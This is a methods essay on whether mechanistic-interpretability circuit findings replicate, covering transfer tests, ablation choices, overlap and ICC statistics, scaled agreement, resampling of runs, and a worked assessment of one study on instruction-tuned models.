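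When ablating run A's heads produces a high share of the effect of ablating run B's, the heads that both runs selected can account for most of that share. Suppose each run selected ten heads, eight of them shared, and ablating only those eight lowers the logit difference by 1.9. Also ablating A's other two heads lowers it by a further 0.2, while also ablating B's other two instead lowers it by a further 0.9. A's full set then has 75% of the effect of B's, but A's two unshared heads have only 22% of the effect of B's two. A claim that different heads are interchangeable should rest on the 22% figure.

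Ablation can miss a set of components that has a backup elsewhere in the model, so researchers should also try keeping only that set and replacing the activity of everything else. They should also run the test in both directions, using sets of equal size. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that copying circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words.

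For models trained separately, step 1 requires matching heads one-to-one, for example by their attention patterns. The matching can't use importance scores, because pairing the important heads of one model with the important heads of the other would guarantee a good result. The random sets should come from the layers of the matched heads in B, which may differ from the layers of the original heads in A. A low share may mean that the heads do different work or that the matching paired the wrong ones.

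### Different edges with similar effects

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a version of this test on their copying circuits. They started with the edges common to all five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a mixture), added the edges specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the other four.

| Model | Gain on own condition | Gain on the others | Share | Gain from random edges |
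|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% | 0.014 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% | 0.010 |

Edges that looked specific to one kind of word therefore helped almost as much with the others. The test can also detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different components for copying and recall. Using their method, they found that these circuits differed in both structure and function.

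But the test may have been easier to pass than it sounds. In all five models, the gain on a circuit's own condition equals the gap in performance between the common edges and the full circuit. This suggests the researchers added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including many that also belong to other conditions' circuits. A separate result doesn't have this problem. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from repeated searches on one frequency band, but each circuit was about as accurate on the other searches' test prompts as on its own.

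### The replacement activity can change the result

To ablate a component, researchers replace its activity with something else, such as zeros, an average or the activity from another prompt. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros, the gain of 0.756 in Pythia-1.4B fell to 0.004. Dividing by 0.004 would give a meaningless share.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the replacement can make the worse of two circuits look better. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's, and by how often they gave the right answer (usually the full model's own answer) on new prompts. For circuits that four automated methods found in language models, the circuit that scored better on one measure scored worse on the other in 13–24% of pairs, even when the replacements came from other prompts.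 In a separate set of circuits for the later-year task, this happened in 4% of pairs with replacements from other prompts and 53% with zeros.

Many of these disagreements were narrow. With replacements from other prompts, the automated circuit that looked better on the first measure was on average only 1 to 2 percentage points worse on the second. Geng and colleagues also restored some of the model's original activity in 100 disagreements, which reversed the ranking in 96. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a search that long might overturn many correct rankings too. The results still show that the ranking of two circuits can depend on the replacement. A transfer test should therefore use the same replacement for all the sets it compares, then repeat the comparison with a second kind of replacement.

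### Function that is steadier than membership

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to steer a model, which means adding a fixed direction to its activity to make a behaviour less likely. The method links sparse-autoencoder features in different layers if they are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions. It keeps the 30 links most specific to prompts that show the behaviour, compared with a contrasting set of prompts. In each layer, it averages the directions of the linked features to get a steering vector.

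They repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-2B with two random draws of the example prompts, once for toxic text and once for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user prefers).

| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index for edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Jaccard index for features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

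Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the vectors' stability to averaging, which makes the exact choice of edges in the circuit matter less. This is only part of the explanation. If all the features pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity of two averages would roughly equal the proportion of features they share, which is 0.93 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. The measured similarity is close to this for toxicity but much higher for sycophancy, so the sycophancy features must have pointed in similar directions, which would allow one to substitute for another.

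The steady reduction in toxicity is weaker evidence of a shared function than it looks. In another experiment, Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random one, and steering still reduced toxicity by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. For sycophancy, the random version didn't produce acceptably fluent text, so the stable reduction there is stronger evidence. But that reduction wasn't stable under every change of data. With a new contrasting set from the same source, it fell from 0.070 to 0.014, the edges had a Jaccard index of only 0.20 with the originals, and the vectors' similarity was 0.45.

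In 2024, Tigges and colleagues had reported a similar split between function and membership in models at different stages of training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the right name in the Mary-and-John task after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, head 9 of layer 5 lost its function of continuing sequences such as days of the week, just as head 0 of layer 11 gained it.

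Tigges and colleagues split the algorithm into three steps to check whether it had changed. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating heads of the expected type by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the next step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer, with no dramatic shifts when individual heads changed roles. Heads of the expected types therefore continued to account for much of the effect, but the ratio doesn't identify what accounted for the rest. The researchers chose the heads at each checkpoint by testing what they did, so the comparison didn't depend on the heads' index numbers and could also work for separately trained models. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might give different results.

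### Agreement above chance without matching answers

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reports what looks like the opposite case. Mahale examined whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model, since European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task, and varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the replacement activity, the measure of success and the sample of prompts. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

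A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mattered most (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit was. The statements for two circuits differed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of circuits) was that a large circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour, and the next most common (28%) was that a small circuit in the late layers did.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time overall, compared with 42% for random circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, however, the statements differed less often for random circuits, because those circuits included nearly every component and so nearly always led to the same description.

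The median Jaccard index between two circuits was only 0.04, but circuit size affects this figure too. In 18% of pairs, one circuit had 10 edges and the other 10,000, so their index could not exceed 0.001.

To compare function, Mahale recorded whether each circuit got each prompt right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. For example, two circuits that are each right 72% of the time would agree on about 60% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

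That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right 51% of the time. If answers are scored only by comparing the two names, that is about as good as guessing, so these circuits don't perform the task and we shouldn't expect their answers to match. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, yet their kappa was also below 0.05. Their low kappa shows that the few mistakes fell on different prompts, but two such circuits could still work the same way on all the others.

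The paper also doesn't report whether every circuit was judged on the same prompts. In this study, the seed determines which prompts are used. If each circuit was judged on its own sample, the kappa between two circuits with different seeds would be near zero however similar the circuits were.

On individual prompts, Mahale's results may not differ much from those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, except in the smallest model. But the circuits were 88–96% accurate, so they would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The evidence that the circuits are interchangeable therefore comes from how well they transfer, which Mahale did not test. The two studies also made different comparisons, since Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly varied the data and kept the method fixed.

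### An unstable selection with no effect

CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and a word written in a picture of a cat can make it label the picture as a goose. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for the heads that read text in images. They trained a dictionary of features for the heads and ranked the heads by how strongly their features responded to text. Suppressing the selected heads raised average accuracy on one set of misleading images from 55% to 70% across five versions of CLIP. When they retrained the dictionaries for one version with two new seeds, the method selected the same heads.

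They then applied the method to the image encoders of three larger models that answer questions about pictures, training the dictionaries twice for each. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, the two selections were identical or differed by one head, and switching off the selected heads improved accuracy on misleading images. In InternVL3.5, the Jaccard index between the selections fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest. Switching off those heads changed the number of correct answers by at most 3 out of 3,166.

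Liu and colleagues suggest that where the selection is unstable, there is no localized circuit to find. This is plausible, but only one model shows the pattern. InternVL was also less easily misled to begin with, so any intervention had less to improve.

A stable selection doesn't guarantee that the chosen heads are special either, and a transfer test can reveal this only if it includes random sets for comparison. In Gemma, on the easy and medium questions, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off the same number of selected heads in the same layers. Switching off the selected heads did better only on the hard questions, with 28 more correct answers, and the comparison used just one random set.

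### When several circuits are correct

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would determine its value uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether circuits are identifiable. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 possible interpretations each as a series of logic gates. In a larger set of small networks, none had exactly one such explanation.

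If two teams each found one of the 85 circuits at random, they would report the same one only about 1% of the time, even though both circuits would meet the standard the teams had used. Low overlap between the two circuits would then not mean that the replication had failed.

That standard is loose, since a circuit only has to give the right answers when everything else is removed. Adding a useless connection to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit, so some of the 85 may be near-duplicates. Méloux and colleagues say that choosing the simplest circuit still doesn't give a unique answer. They also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, so the numbers from toy networks may not carry over to language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest that the basic problem still occurs in language models.

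Two runs may find circuits with little overlap because both circuits are valid or because the scores are noisy. A team whose circuit failed to reappear could use the first explanation as an excuse, so it has to test both circuits in the same model and show that each accounts for the behaviour about equally well. If A's set has almost the full effect of B's own, and the reverse is also true, the runs have probably found interchangeable sets. If neither set transfers, the claim about those components has not replicated.

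The argument also weakens the original paper's claim. If a different set of components does the job equally well, the paper was wrong to say that it had found *the* circuit, even if everything it reported about its own circuit was true. In practice, an engineer who removes one circuit to stop a behaviour may find that another keeps it going, and a monitor that reads a few chosen heads may miss the behaviour when other heads produce it. If two accounts attribute the same behaviour to different layers, a regulator could not accept both just because each circuit works on its own.

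Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. For example, someone who steers a model towards less sycophantic answers has little reason to care which edges produced the steering vector. But researchers who take this position should claim only that their circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. To claim that particular components are essential, they would need to find several sufficient circuits and show that those components appear in all of them.

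## Choosing the statistic and reaching a verdict

Top-*k* overlap, rank-biased overlap (RBO) and the intraclass correlation (ICC) can lead to opposite verdicts on the same two runs, because they measure different kinds of agreement. A team has to specify its claim before it can judge whether the claim replicated.

### Four answers from one pair of runs

Suppose a model has 100 attention heads. One has a true importance score of 30, the other 99 have a true score of 0, and each run adds independent noise with a variance of 1.

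The true scores average 0.3, so their variance is (29.7² + 99 × 0.3²)/99 = 9. With a noise variance of 1, the ICC is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90.

The overlap between the two top tens is far lower. The head with a score of 30 is in both lists every time, but noise alone determines which of the other 99 heads fill the remaining nine places. On average, the runs share 9²/99 = 0.82 heads in those nine places. Adding the top head gives 1.8 shared heads out of ten, or a Jaccard index of about 0.10.

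For RBO, the top *d* of both lists contain the leading head and share an average of (*d* − 1)²/99 others, so the expected agreement at depth *d* is

$$E[A_d] = \frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \frac{(d-1)^2}{99}\right)$$

With *p* = 0.9, the leading head contributes 0.26 and all the others together contribute 0.08, for a total of 0.34.

Spearman's correlation multiplies each head's distance from the middle rank in one run by its distance in the other, sums the products, and divides by the largest possible sum, which is 83,325 for 100 heads. The leading head is 49.5 places from the middle in both runs and adds 2,450. The other 99 together add about 25, so the correlation is about 0.03.

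In a second model with the same noise, ten heads have a true score of 6 and the other 90 have a true score of 0.

| | One head at 30 | Ten heads at 6 | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Heads shared in the top 10 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Jaccard index | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0 |

The first model's results are more repeatable by the ICC, but the second model's are more repeatable by every other measure. All of these numbers are correct. In the first model, the ICC supports the claim that one head has an effect of about 30 and the rest have almost none. It doesn't support a list of ten important heads, because nine of them would be noise, and without the leading head the ICC would be 0. The overlap of 1.8 shows that a top ten was the wrong thing to report, whereas the overlap would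 be perfect with *k* = 1.

In the second model, the overlap supports a list of ten heads. These heads are equally important, so noise determines their order, and the RBO of 0.53 correctly indicates that the order doesn't repeat. Spearman's correlation is low in both models because it mostly reflects the order of the heads that do nothing.

### From the claim to the statistic

| Claim | Statistic | What else the claim needs |
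|---|---|---|
| These *k* heads are the important ones | Top-*k* overlap, corrected for chance | The scores just above and below the cutoff |
| The leading heads come in this order | RBO, with *p* fixed in advance | Standard errors for the gaps between the leading heads |
| The heads have effects of these sizes | ICC(2,1), or ICC(3,1) if only the differences between heads matter | The same units in both runs, and new prompts for the heads that the team selected |
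| This mechanism produces the behaviour | A functional test, such as the transfer test | Random sets of components for comparison |

Some claims don't need any of these statistics. If a paper reports that removing one particular head lowers the logit difference by 0.9, a second team can measure that head's effect and give a standard error. An ICC over all the heads would mostly describe heads the paper made no claim about.

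A claim about a mechanism needs the most evidence, and there are intermediate steps between matching lists and a full functional test. Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled heads in their copying circuits by where they attend. Previous-token heads were much more common among the heads shared by all conditions than elsewhere, and the same was true of induction heads in the three largest models. In Pythia-410M, seven of the eight induction heads were in the shared group. Earlier research had identified these two types of head as the parts of a copying mechanism, so this is better evidence than overlap alone that the shared part of the circuit does the copying. But the labels come from attention patterns on the copying task itself, and they don't measure how much each head contributes.

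### Proposed pass marks

Three of the studies in this field propose thresholds for stable or high agreement. They differ enormously in how much agreement they require.

| Proposal | Threshold | What it means for two top-ten lists |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples | About nine shared |
| Pandere and colleagues | Jaccard index above 0.6 is high | At least eight shared |
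| | Jaccard index below 0.3 is low | At most four shared |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Jaccard lift of at least 2 | An average of 0.8 shared, with 250 features |
| | ICC of at least 0.5 | No fixed number |

The lift threshold is much too lenient for lists of this size. Van der Ben and colleagues calculate the Jaccard index expected by chance as *k*/(2*N* − *k*), where *N* is the number of features. With *k* = 10 and *N* = 250, this is 10/490 = 0.020, so a lift of 2 requires an index of 0.041. If two lists share *x* features, their index is *x*/(20 − *x*), which reaches 0.041 at *x* = 0.78. Lists can therefore pass while sharing, on average, less than one feature out of ten. A single pair passes if it shares at least one feature, which happens by chance 34% of the time. Averaging over many pairs makes passing by chance less likely, but it doesn't raise the required overlap.

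The same threshold can also be impossible to reach. If two runs each select 100 of a model's 144 heads, the expected index by this formula is 0.53, so even identical lists have a lift of only 1.9. The meaning of a fixed lift therefore depends on *k* and *N*.

An ICC of 0.5 means that the noise in one run is as large as the lasting differences between components. That may be enough to compare averages over many components, but it is poor for choosing individual ones. Van der Ben and colleagues call their two thresholds a minimum condition for comparing papers and say that passing both doesn't guarantee valid scores. The two can conflict, as they do for the model with one dominant head, whose ICC of 0.90 counts as excellent on the scale they use but whose Jaccard lift of about 1.9 just fails.

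Méloux and colleagues set the strictest threshold, 0.8, and are the most cautious about it. They call it a tentative suggestion, want the field to discuss principled thresholds, and ask researchers whose circuits fall short to add a caveat rather than withdraw the result. This caution is sensible, because replacing an edge at the cutoff with a nearly equal one lowers the index as much as losing the most important edge. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. A large circuit can also pass too easily, since two random selections of 89% of a model's components have an index of 0.8.

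Unlike the lift threshold, the fixed Jaccard thresholds don't adjust for the agreement expected by chance. Pandere and colleagues use theirs to compare two models, so their thresholds also need to allow for how much two analyses of the same model would differ. No single number can do this for every model, task and cutoff.

### Placing a result between chance and a repeat

A better scale has the null baseline at 0 and the repeat ceiling at 1:

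$$\text{scaled agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{null}}{\text{repeat} - \text{null}}$$

Suppose two analyses of one model with 144 heads share 14 of their top 20, and a second model shares 13 with the first. Two random lists of 20 would share 20²/144 = 2.8 on average. The scaled agreement is (13 − 2.8)/(14 − 2.8) = 0.91, so the two models differ only slightly more than two analyses of the same model do. If the second model shared only 8 heads, the scaled agreement would be 0.46, and variation between analyses would not explain most of the shortfall.

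This is the usual chance correction with the repeat ceiling in place of perfect agreement. It works with any of the statistics, provided all three numbers use the same measure, cutoff and amount of data.

The repeat also has to vary everything that varied in the comparison, except what the team is studying. If two models were analysed on different prompts, the repeat needs different prompts too. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, has a suitable design. It searched for a circuit for each task five times, each time on a new data sample, and compared the tasks within each repetition. Comparing one task's circuits between repetitions would give the repeat ceiling from the same runs.

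When two models are not equally stable, each has its own ceiling. Suppose repeats share 16 of 20 heads in model A and 10 of 20 in model B, while A and B share 11. The scaled agreement is 0.62 using A's ceiling, 1.14 using B's, and 0.80 using the average. The average is a reasonable choice, but readers should see both ceilings, because a value above 1 would otherwise look like a mistake.

The scale stops being useful if the ceiling is close to the null. In one of Sheng and Fu's comparisons, the ceiling was about 0.79 and the null about 0.76, so changing the observed index by 0.01 would move the scaled value by a third of the distance from null to ceiling. The verdict in such a case should be that the comparison can't show whether the components replicated.

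A scaled value close to 1 doesn't show that the ranking is dependable. The copying circuits for rare and common words in Pythia-1.4B scored about 0.95 on this scale, but their raw Jaccard index was only 0.37. Even repeats overlapped so little that the data don't support a claim that any particular set of edges replicated.

The repeat ceiling also cannot reveal an error that every run makes. Zhang and Wang found that head L4H11 in GPT-2 small ranks seventh by exact patching on the Mary-and-John task, but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Two teams that both used attribution patching could agree perfectly on a top twenty that leaves this head out. A correction based on how the gradient changes moved the head up to 12th. Checking the leading components and those just below the cutoff by exact patching takes little compute and can find such cases.

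### Uncertainty when pairs share runs

Overlaps between pairs of runs aren't independent, because each run appears in several pairs. Brain researchers have the same problem when they correlate every person's scan with every other person's. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, a guide to the method, warns that the shared subjects inflate the degrees of freedom and that researchers should never use ordinary one-sample *t*-tests on these values.

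Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied whether language models that produce text in different ways also make different mistakes. They write any quantity measured on pairs as

$$x_{ij} = \mu + g_i + g_j + e_{ij}$$

For replications, *g_i* would be how well run *i* tends to agree with other runs, and *e_ij* whatever is particular to the pair. If these terms are independent, the average over all pairs of *R* runs has variance

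$$\frac{4\sigma_g^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{R(R-1)}$$

Someone who treated the pairs as independent would instead divide the variance of a single pair, 2σ_g² + σ_e², by the number of pairs. Suppose σ_g and σ_e are both 0.05.

| Runs | Pairs | Correct standard error | Standard error if pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.047 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.023 | 0.006 |

With twenty runs, the mistaken standard error is less than a third of the correct one. Adding runs makes the mistake worse, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of runs.

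The solution is to resample the runs:

1. Draw *R* runs at random with replacement from the *R* that the team completed.
2. Calculate the agreement for every pair in the draw, leaving out any pair that consists of a run and its own copy.
3. Average these values.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Tieman and Markou resampled models rather than pairs, because each of their 38 models appeared in 37 of the 703 pairs. *Characterizing the spatiotemporal features of functional connectivity*, a brain-imaging study, resampled people because an earlier comparison had found that this gave fewer false positives than resampling the pairwise values. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) describes one of several versions of this approach, the vertex bootstrap, which replaces self-comparisons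 with random draws from the real comparisons. In large samples, it gives the right mean and variance, which some other methods used for paired data do not.

Three runs provide little information, whatever the method. Resampling them with replacement gives only ten distinct combinations, and three of those are a single run drawn three times, which leaves no pairs of different runs to compare. Listing the three pairwise values is more honest than giving an interval.

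For scaled agreement between two models, the team should resample each model's runs separately and recalculate the observed agreement and both ceilings every time. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the ceilings. An interval that includes 1 doesn't prove that the two models agree with each other as well as repeat runs of the same model do, since a very wide interval would also include 1. To claim this, the team should decide beforehand the lowest scaled agreement it would accept, and then check that the whole interval lies above that value.

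### Assessing one study from start to finish

The study by Pandere and colleagues is a good example because it reports more than most. They compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradict a learned fact. They conclude that tuning "gates" the circuit rather than rewiring it, meaning that the same heads carry out the task in both versions, with different strengths.

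The basic design is sound. A tuned model inherits its base model's attention heads, so heads in the two models can be matched by their position. The study set its thresholds in advance and first established that the tuned models behaved differently. When the prompt contained a one-sentence falsehood, the base models followed it in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned models in 22% to 37%.

The evidence on membership of the top ten is strong. The two versions shared eight of their top ten heads in Llama and nine in both Qwen and Gemma. When the falsehood was expanded into a longer, persuasive passage, they shared eight in Llama, ten in Qwen and eight in Gemma. Even under the null restricted to the upper half of the layers, the probability of eight shared heads is about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

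The label "high" is less secure for Qwen. With the short falsehood, its overlap falls from 0.82 for the top ten heads to 0.54 for the top twenty, below the paper's threshold of 0.6. The final table instead gives Qwen 0.60, the average of 0.67 for the heads that favour the prompt and 0.54 for those that favour memory. One fewer shared head in either list would have put the average below the threshold.

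The order of the leading heads was also similar, with an RBO of 0.72 to 0.80 at *p* = 0.9. Unrelated rankings of this many heads would average less than 0.04. Qwen had the lowest RBO despite sharing nine of its top ten, so its shared heads changed places more than Llama's did. Over all heads, Kendall's correlation was 0.64 to 0.75. Spearman's was 0.82 to 0.91 for absolute scores but 0.65 to 0.84 for signed ones. Part of the agreement in absolute scores therefore comes from ignoring whether a head favours the prompt or memory, though many of the sign changes could be noise in heads with scores near zero.

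The ablation results are better than the paper suggests. The test measured how much less often the model followed the prompt when the five heads that most favoured it were suppressed. The paper describes the effect as weaker after tuning and attributes this to a floor effect, because the tuned models rarely follow the prompt to begin with and the rate has little room to fall. Dividing each fall by the starting rate supports that explanation.

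| Model | Rate of following the prompt | Change after suppressing the five heads | Share of the rate lost | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.675 | −0.31 | 46% | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.263 | −0.10 | 38% | −0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen, base | 0.645 | −0.41 | 64% | −0.03 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.220 | −0.12 | 55% | 0.02 ± 0.08 |
| Gemma, base | 0.870 | −0.83 | 95% | 0.00 ± 0.03 |
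| Gemma, tuned | 0.369 | −0.34 | 92% | 0.00 ± 0.03 |

Suppressing the heads had nearly as large a proportional effect in the tuned models as in the base ones. In all six models, the selected heads also had a larger effect than any of ten random sets from the same layers. The evidence was weakest for the tuned version of Qwen, where the effect was less than two standard deviations from the random average. For the heads that favour memory, the selected set had a larger effect than all ten random sets in only four models, and both exceptions were versions of Llama.

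Pandere and colleagues also report that all 36 interventions changed behaviour in the predicted direction, and give a probability of 2⁻³⁶ for this happening by chance. That calculation treats the results as 36 independent coin tosses. The consistency is impressive, but there are far fewer than 36 independent results, because amplifying and suppressing the same set of heads are closely related tests, and each tuned model is a modified copy of its base model.

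The study reports no second analysis of a single model on fresh prompts, so it has no repeat ceiling. This matters little for the heads, because an overlap of eight or nine out of ten can't be far below any ceiling. For the edges, it could change the conclusion. Qwen's two versions shared 28 of their top 50 edges. If two analyses of the base model would share 45, the scaled agreement is 0.62 and tuning probably changed some of the edges. If they would share only 30, the scaled agreement is 0.93 and there is little sign that tuning changed anything. The study used identical prompts for Llama and Qwen but found different edge overlaps, and it takes this as evidence that the data didn't cause the difference. Identical prompts do rule out a difference in content, but edge scores could still be noisier in Qwen.

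The existing data are enough to estimate the ceiling. The 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen could be split into two halves. Comparing the base model on one half with the base model on the other would estimate the ceiling, and comparing the base model on one half with the tuned model on the other would give the agreement to measure against it. Using the same prompts for both versions tends to inflate agreement, and the second comparison would avoid that. The result would still apply mainly to sport, since 70% of these prompts are about which sport an athlete plays.

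The study's evidence is weakest for reweighting. The abstract and discussion say that tuning reweights the same heads. That is a claim about effect sizes, but the study reports no ICC or other comparison of them. Instead, it compares an index that runs from −1 for a head that only favours memory to +1 for one that only favours the prompt. The average shift in this index was tiny (−0.009, +0.003 and −0.046 in the three families), and in one family it was towards the prompt. The index also divides by the head's total effect, so it would stay the same if tuning halved the head's effects in both directions.

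The verdict depends on the claim. The study shows that largely the same ten heads matter before and after tuning, and it gives good causal evidence that the leading prompt-following heads matter in both versions. It also justifies rejecting the idea that tuning builds a new set of heads. We can't tell whether the edges changed without a repeat ceiling. The claim that only the strength of the heads changed has not been tested.

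### What to report

Several 2026 papers argue that interpretability results need to be easier to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about one network's mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines, including null baselines and causal tests, as biologists did when they agreed on the minimum information to report for gene-activity experiments. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

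Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that evaluates research by running its code. It found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of 30 interpretability projects, though AI agents had produced 20 of the projects and a single failed check in any of three evaluations was enough to count. The system agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks, but on only about 45% when it couldn't see or run the code. In one project, a repeat run found an overlapping circuit, so comparing components alone would have missed that the correlation was 0.72 instead of the published 0.66. The two values differed because the original had used only a subset of the examples.

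A report of a replication should include:

- **The claim and the test.** The statistic, the cutoff or persistence, and the threshold for success, with a note of which ones the team fixed before seeing the results.
- **The runs.** What differed between them, what each seed controlled, how the team matched components, and every completed run, including those it excluded.
- **The scoring.** The number of distinct prompts, how the team altered them, and the scoring method. When Méloux and colleagues altered prompts by adding random noise, the stability of the circuits depended on how strong the noise was.
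- **The counts.** "8 of 10 heads, out of 672" is clearer than a ratio or a lift. The report should also give the ranks of the missing heads in the other run and the rule for ties. Sheng and Fu state for one of their analyses that there were no ties at the cutoff, which settles the matter in a sentence.
- **The scale.** The null baseline, the repeat ceiling, and an interval from resampling whole runs.
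- **The functional test.** The effect of the shared components, next to the effects of enough random sets to show their spread.
- **The gaps.** Which tests the team ran on which models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* tested head overlap in twelve models but patched individual heads in only three, and it publishes a table of which experiments cover which models.
- **The data.** The code and the score of every component on every prompt.

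With the full scores, a reader can choose another cutoff, calculate a different statistic or split the prompts to estimate the repeat ceiling. Scores for attention heads are easy to share because they take up little space. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so the scores for both versions on 764 prompts come to about a million numbers, which fit in a file of roughly 4 megabytes.
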